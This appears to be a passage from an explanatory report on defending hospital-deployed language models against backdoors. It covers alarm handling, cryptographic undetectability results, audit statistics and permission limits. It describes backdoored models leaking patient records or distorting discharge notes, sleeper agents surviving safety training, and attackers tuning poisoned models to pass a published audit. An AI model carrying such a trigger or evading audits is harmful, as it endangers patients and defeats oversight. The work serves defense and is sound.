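With 200 requests from a small ward, the false positive rate averages 0.5 percent, and there is a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 1.5 percent. With a full year's 6,000 notes, these figures fall to 0.017 and 0.05 percent. Because the threshold is the highest score, a single unusual request may also raise it so much that the detector misses real triggers.

Running the model on archived cases is quicker than waiting for new ones. A hospital should leave out the cases it used for fine-tuning, because the model may process familiar text differently. On a classified network, the operator may have no archive that it can legally copy to the test machine. Public documents are a poor substitute, since an anomaly detector calibrated on them might flag every classified document.

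If there is too little traffic to set a reliable threshold, staff can review the five highest-scoring requests each week. This fixes the workload in advance and doesn't require an estimate of the false positive rate. It doesn't guarantee that staff will catch a trigger, though, and if there were six triggered requests in a week, they would leave at least one unread.

Low traffic affects estimates of the detection rate less, because the hospital can plant a backdoor in a copy of its model and generate as many triggered requests as it likes.

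### What to do when an alarm sounds

One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked who could act on a finding. A deployer should answer both questions before the first alarm, because the person on duty at night may not have the authority to switch off a clinical system.

| Step | On an ambiguous alarm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
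| Withdraw the model's permissions | Yes | Easy to reverse, and limits harm from any cause |
| Preserve evidence | Yes | Harmless if the alarm is false, and often impossible later |
| Have staff check each answer | Yes | Works without knowing the cause |
| Stop the adapter and use the base model | If the possible harm is serious | Helps only if the adapter is the cause |
| Ask other users to check the same checkpoint | Yes, as a private query | They may have evidence that settles the question |
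| Accuse the publisher in public | No | Hard to undo |

For an agent, the operator first withdraws permissions by cancelling its access tokens and blocking its outgoing connections. This stops the agent from sending records, whether the cause is a backdoor, a prompt injection or malware. It does not prevent bad discharge notes, so a doctor has to compare each new note with the patient's record until the investigation ends.

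Staff should preserve evidence before they restart or retrain anything. They should save the adapter, the base model, the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings, any long-term memory and the logs, along with a checksum of each file. They should also suspend automatic deletion. Customers who use a model through a company's API don't have the weights and can't prevent an update, so they should ask the company in writing to keep its copy of the model and logs.

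The server can easily stop a separate LoRA adapter by no longer adding BA*x* and computing only W₀*x*, which restores the base model within seconds. If the hospital has merged the adapter into the weights, it needs a saved copy of the base. The base model will probably write worse notes because it lacks the fine-tuning, and it is no safer if the backdoor was already in the base. A poisoned chat template would also survive the switch. Writing the notes by hand is the safer fallback for a task where an error could kill someone.

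Switching to another supplier's model takes much longer without preparation. On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, about a week after the deadline. This was a planned replacement, not an emergency, but it suggests that deployers should test their fallback in advance. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the move, said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

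The investigators can then repeat the suspicious request on an isolated machine, with and without the adapter, using both the original chat template and a clean one. They should run each of these four versions many times, because a model's answers vary. Behavior that appears only with the adapter suggests the fine-tuning is the cause, and behavior that appears only with the original template suggests tampering in the model file. If the behavior appears in all four versions, the base model or the request may be the cause. If it never appears, the alarm may have been false, or the isolated machine may lack part of the trigger, such as the date.

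Other users of the same checkpoint may be at risk while this goes on. A hospital can send them the file's checksum and a description of the behavior without disclosing any patient's record. The checksum won't match a copy that someone has merged or compressed, so the message should also name the base model, the adapter and the site the file was downloaded from. No central body collects such reports, according to a study cited by Rao and colleagues. Workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also pointed out that open-weight models are "impossible to retract", so a publisher that removes a compromised file can't recall the existing copies. The operator of a classified network may need permission to tell the developer that anything happened.

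## What monitoring cannot rule out

A plan for handling alarms is useful only if an alarm sounds. Suppose a hospital's monitors run for a year and find nothing wrong. The hospital may conclude that its model is clean, but a skeptic could reply with this argument:

1. The hospital sees the model's behavior only on inputs that occur.
2. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident.
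3. Nothing inside the model need reveal the backdoor.
4. A clean record is therefore no evidence that the weights are clean.

The argument doesn't apply to model C, whose weakened refusals need no trigger. If the year's traffic includes harmful requests and the model refuses them all, that is good evidence that its refusals are intact. For a model with a backdoor, the conclusion depends on all three premises.

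### Inputs that occur

The first premise is true of every monitor that reads live text or logs actions. An auditor can choose the inputs but can try only a tiny share of the possible ones.

A hospital could fail to find a backdoor for years and still stop it at its first use, because a backdoor does no harm until its trigger arrives, and the trigger is then one of the inputs the hospital sees.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. In the paper's game, an attacker starts with a function, a simple stand-in for a model, and receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. One way for the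 defender to win is to learn the function from its answers to other inputs, predict its answer to this one, and raise an alarm if the prediction is wrong.

An efficient defender can win if the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win for computer circuits in general. Nobody has proved which result applies to language models. The game also favors the defender because its trigger is random, whereas a real attacker chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger in the game.

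### Triggers that never occur by accident

A string of twenty random letters will not turn up in a discharge note by chance, so the second premise is true of some triggers. But the attacker needs a way to get those letters into a prompt. Someone who poisons a public dataset usually can't type into a hospital's system, and would need a trigger that occurs in ordinary use, such as a date or the name of a drug. The hospital then has some chance of seeing the bad behavior, if its staff can recognize it. A trigger that never occurs by accident is more useful to an insider, or to someone who can send the hospital a referral letter.

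Fragments of a trigger often work too, but this hardly helps a monitor that relies on one appearing in the input, because a fragment of a random string is also unlikely to occur by chance.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

The best support for the third premise comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a customer, to sort inputs into categories such as loans to approve and loans to reject. A secret key lets the company change any input slightly to get the answer it wants. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

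The theorem has a black-box version, for a customer who can only send inputs and read answers, and a white-box version, for a customer who also has the weights and the training data.

| What the customer has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models, which fix a random first layer and train only the last | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard |
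| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | It is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network |

The black-box result is very general and shows that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. If a hospital could only send text to such a classifier, the skeptic would be right that no amount of testing could find the backdoor.

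The white-box results are much narrower. In both, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Fine-tuning a language model instead starts from existing weights and changes them by training on examples. The theorem also doesn't cover a defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model and can subtract its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would probably not be undetectable.

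Later proofs cover more kinds of model, but none covers a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the network, which means rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it operates. The paper extends the idea to language models only in theory. A hospital that downloads Mixtral expects ordinary weights, so obfuscation would itself be suspicious.

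*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from a defender with unlimited computing power. The proof applies to networks with many layers, but the first layer must be random and fixed, and the others must never turn a small change into a very large one or the reverse. Language models learn their first layer, so the proof does not cover them.

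*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of undetectability for already-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the clean model to which the researchers added noise, not with the clean model itself. It also discusses a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues wrote directly into a language model's weights. No efficient search can find an input that activates this backdoor, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who examines the weights.

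For a language model fine-tuned by ordinary training, the third premise is therefore neither proved nor disproved.

### Backdoors made by ordinary training

Unlike the theorem's attacker, an attacker who can only poison training data can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The model has to use labeled examples to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

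Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacked models applied this rule to new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 percent. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacked models got 82 to 87 percent of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new lists, and neither did the defender's models.

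This result rules out one kind of perfect concealment, but it doesn't help a hospital find a backdoor it has never seen in use. Kaneko shows only that a defender can reconstruct the rule from examples of the trigger, and after a first incident, a hospital might have one example instead of thousands. In another experiment, the defender generated its own examples with a search program, which worked well for triggers of up to eight strings that all had to be present. But the program searched for inputs that produced a known bad output, and a hospital wouldn't know what output to look for.

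The best objection to the third premise is that, in experiments so far, backdoors made by ordinary training have often left traces in a model's activations, its weights or the text it leaks. These traces may appear early. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked their Harry Potter model during training, related prompts already stood out after a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still activating on many prompts without the trigger.

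Researchers made these backdoors and mostly didn't try to hide them. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to expose than ones an attacker has hardened. Their strongest attempt to hide the Harry Potter backdoor nearly disabled it, but after a milder attempt it still worked 48 percent of the time, and the Harry Potter questions fell from first place to 31st out of 518 groups. The milder attempt should worry a hospital more, because an auditor who read only the top 20 groups would have missed those questions, and a backdoor that works about half the time might be enough for an attacker.

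The traces make the third premise doubtful for careless attackers, but there is little evidence about careful ones. A clean result from a detector that looks for traces is therefore some evidence against an attack, but how strong that evidence is still has to be assessed.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose one model in 100 from some source is compromised. This starting estimate is called the prior. The hospital audits the model with the full set of tools that Egler and colleagues tested, which detected 56.2 percent of malicious models at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 10,000 models, the expected results are:

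| | Fails the audit | Passes the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 155 | 9,845 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,845 models that pass, 44 are compromised, or about 0.45 percent. Of the 155 that fail, 56 are compromised, or about 36 percent. In general, if *p* is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a model is compromised after it passes is

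P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Passing an audit is weak evidence that a model is clean, lowering the probability that it is compromised by a little more than half. Failing an audit changes that probability far more, although the model is still more likely to be clean than compromised.

The figure for a failed audit is also less certain than the figure for a pass. The 1 percent false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models, and the true rate could plausibly be 5 percent. The chance of compromise after a fail would then be 10 percent instead of 36, while the chance after a pass would hardly change.

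The same formula shows how much a year without alarms lowers the risk. Here *d* is the chance that someone used the trigger during the year and the monitor caught it. If the chance of use was 20 percent and the monitor catches 90 percent of triggered requests, *d* is 18 percent. Assuming staff have correctly dismissed any false alarms, a clean year lowers a 1 percent risk to about 0.8 percent. If nobody used the trigger, *d* is zero and the risk stays at 1 percent. The skeptic is right about that case, but a hospital can't know that nobody used the trigger.

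### Where the prior comes from

The 1 percent prior is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. With a prior of 0.1 percent, the risk is 0.04 percent after a pass and 5 percent after a fail. With a prior of 10 percent, it is 4.7 percent after a pass and 86 percent after a fail. The prior can therefore matter more than the audit result.

Public records are little help. Matsuoka found no known case of a dormant backdoor in a model's weights causing widespread damage. This should lower the estimate only if someone would have noticed such a case, and the skeptic doubts that anyone would have.

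A hospital can still roughly estimate the prior probability that a model is compromised from how it obtained the model. That probability should be higher for an adapter from an anonymous publisher than for one the hospital trained itself on notes it had checked. It also depends on what counts as compromised. Accidentally weakened refusals are probably far more common than deliberate backdoors, but the 56.2 percent detection rate doesn't apply to them, because Egler and colleagues counted a model trained on the Alpaca dataset as harmless, even though such training can weaken refusals.

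Since no single prior is reliable, it makes sense to try several and see whether the decision changes. If an adapter is easy to replace, the hospital might reject it after a failed audit even at a prior of 0.1 percent, because the resulting 5 percent risk is too high. It might need stronger evidence before giving up a base model that its whole system depends on.

### Backdoors outside the test set

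The 56.2 percent is an average over eight kinds of attack that the researchers chose. The agent caught each kind at least once, but some much less often than others, and it did worst on the model that had learned misaligned behavior from harmless-looking number sequences. Egler and colleagues expect that it may also miss subtler codes, triggers defined by meaning, and poisoned examples whose answers all look correct.

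If the agent detects a new kind of backdoor only as often as it wrongly flags a clean model, a pass is no evidence against that kind of backdoor. If half of all compromised models have such backdoors, the overall detection rate falls to about 29 percent, and the risk remaining after a pass is 0.7 percent instead of 0.45 percent.

Attackers can make detection less likely by preparing for the audit. Egler and colleagues have published their agent's code, which helps hospitals but also lets an attacker audit a poisoned model repeatedly and release it only once it passes. The agent could catch such a model far less often than it caught the eight attacks in the study, whose makers had not tuned them against this agent.

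Passing the same audit repeatedly may also do little to lower the risk. If the audits were independent, passing a second one would lower the risk from 0.45 to 0.2 percent. But if the agent always caught the same 56 of the 100 compromised models, the other 44 would pass every time, and the risk would stay near 0.45 percent however often the hospital repeated the audit. A different kind of test, such as comparing the weights with the base model's, would be more useful than a second run.

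Someone who downloads an adapter usually doesn't get its training data. When the agent could only query the models, it detected 1.4 percent of malicious ones at the same false positive rate, so a pass would leave the risk at almost exactly 1 percent. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise warn that with their own method, "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### Controlling where weights and data come from

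A hospital can reduce the chance that its model has been tampered with by controlling what goes into it. It can download the base model from the developer, verify the file's checksum, fine-tune the model in-house, and compare the training notes with patients' records. Microsoft's account of defense in depth includes securing the systems that build and deploy a model.

If an outside company does the training, the hospital could in principle ask for a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues identify three weaknesses in such proofs. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the paper's white-box backdoors tamper only with those numbers. It works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure, which a hospital that pays a company for its expertise can't do. Producing the proof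 also takes considerably more computation than the training.

Undetectable backdoors could help establish a model's origin. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a trainer can use one as a hidden signature that nobody else can forge and that anyone can check with two queries once the trainer reveals it. This works only for the restricted networks in their theorem, and it would not prove that the trainer was honest.

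Controlling the source only changes whom an organization has to trust. A hospital with perfect records of its own fine-tuning still depends on the developer of the base model, who depends on web pages that strangers wrote.

### Retraining to remove unknown behavior

A hospital could also retrain every model on clean data, whether or not it suspects a backdoor, but results so far are mixed. Sleeper agents survived several kinds of safety training. Huang and colleagues removed most of their backdoors but needed the original triggers to confirm the removal. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training only sometimes weakened backdoors in image classifiers.

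The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but doesn't change at all when trained further by gradient descent, the usual method. A hospital would notice if a whole language model resisted training like this, because the model couldn't learn to write discharge notes. But the paper's black-box backdoors can resist further training in the same way.

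If the problem came from the hospital's own fine-tuning, the surest remedy is to delete the LoRA adapter and train a new one. This removes everything the old adapter added, including behavior nobody found. Retraining takes little more compute than the original run, but the new adapter will learn the same behavior unless the hospital first finds and removes the bad training examples.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask whether a defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some secret inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for three sums:

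1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of the first two answers

The random number cancels out, so the final answer should be x + y. The program never receives *x* and *y* together, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting that particular sum. If each of the three answers is wrong 15 percent of the time, the whole calculation is right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

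The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. This assumption concerns only the task, so it holds even if the attacker built the model. But a discharge note does not resemble these functions, and nobody has found a way to split one into random pieces and reassemble the correct note.

### Limiting what the model can do

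The remaining option is to assume that the model may be compromised and limit the harm it could do. A passed audit cuts the chance of compromise by about half, but blocking all outgoing connections makes it almost impossible for the model to send patient records to an attacker's server, whether or not it has a backdoor. This protection doesn't depend on the prior, the detection rate or the kind of trigger, so the skeptic's argument doesn't apply to it.

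Permissions can be narrow even when the model needs access to confidential data. A model that writes discharge notes needs to read one patient's record at a time and save a draft, but it doesn't need to search the whole database, send email or change a prescription. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a compromised model could ignore written instructions.

Limited permissions don't make the text safe, since even a model that can only write drafts can leave out an allergy. But the hospital can use an ordinary program to copy the allergy list, current medications and laboratory results from the patient's record into every note. The model would then write only the parts that need free text, such as the account of the patient's treatment. A backdoor could still distort that account, so a doctor has to check it against the record before signing.
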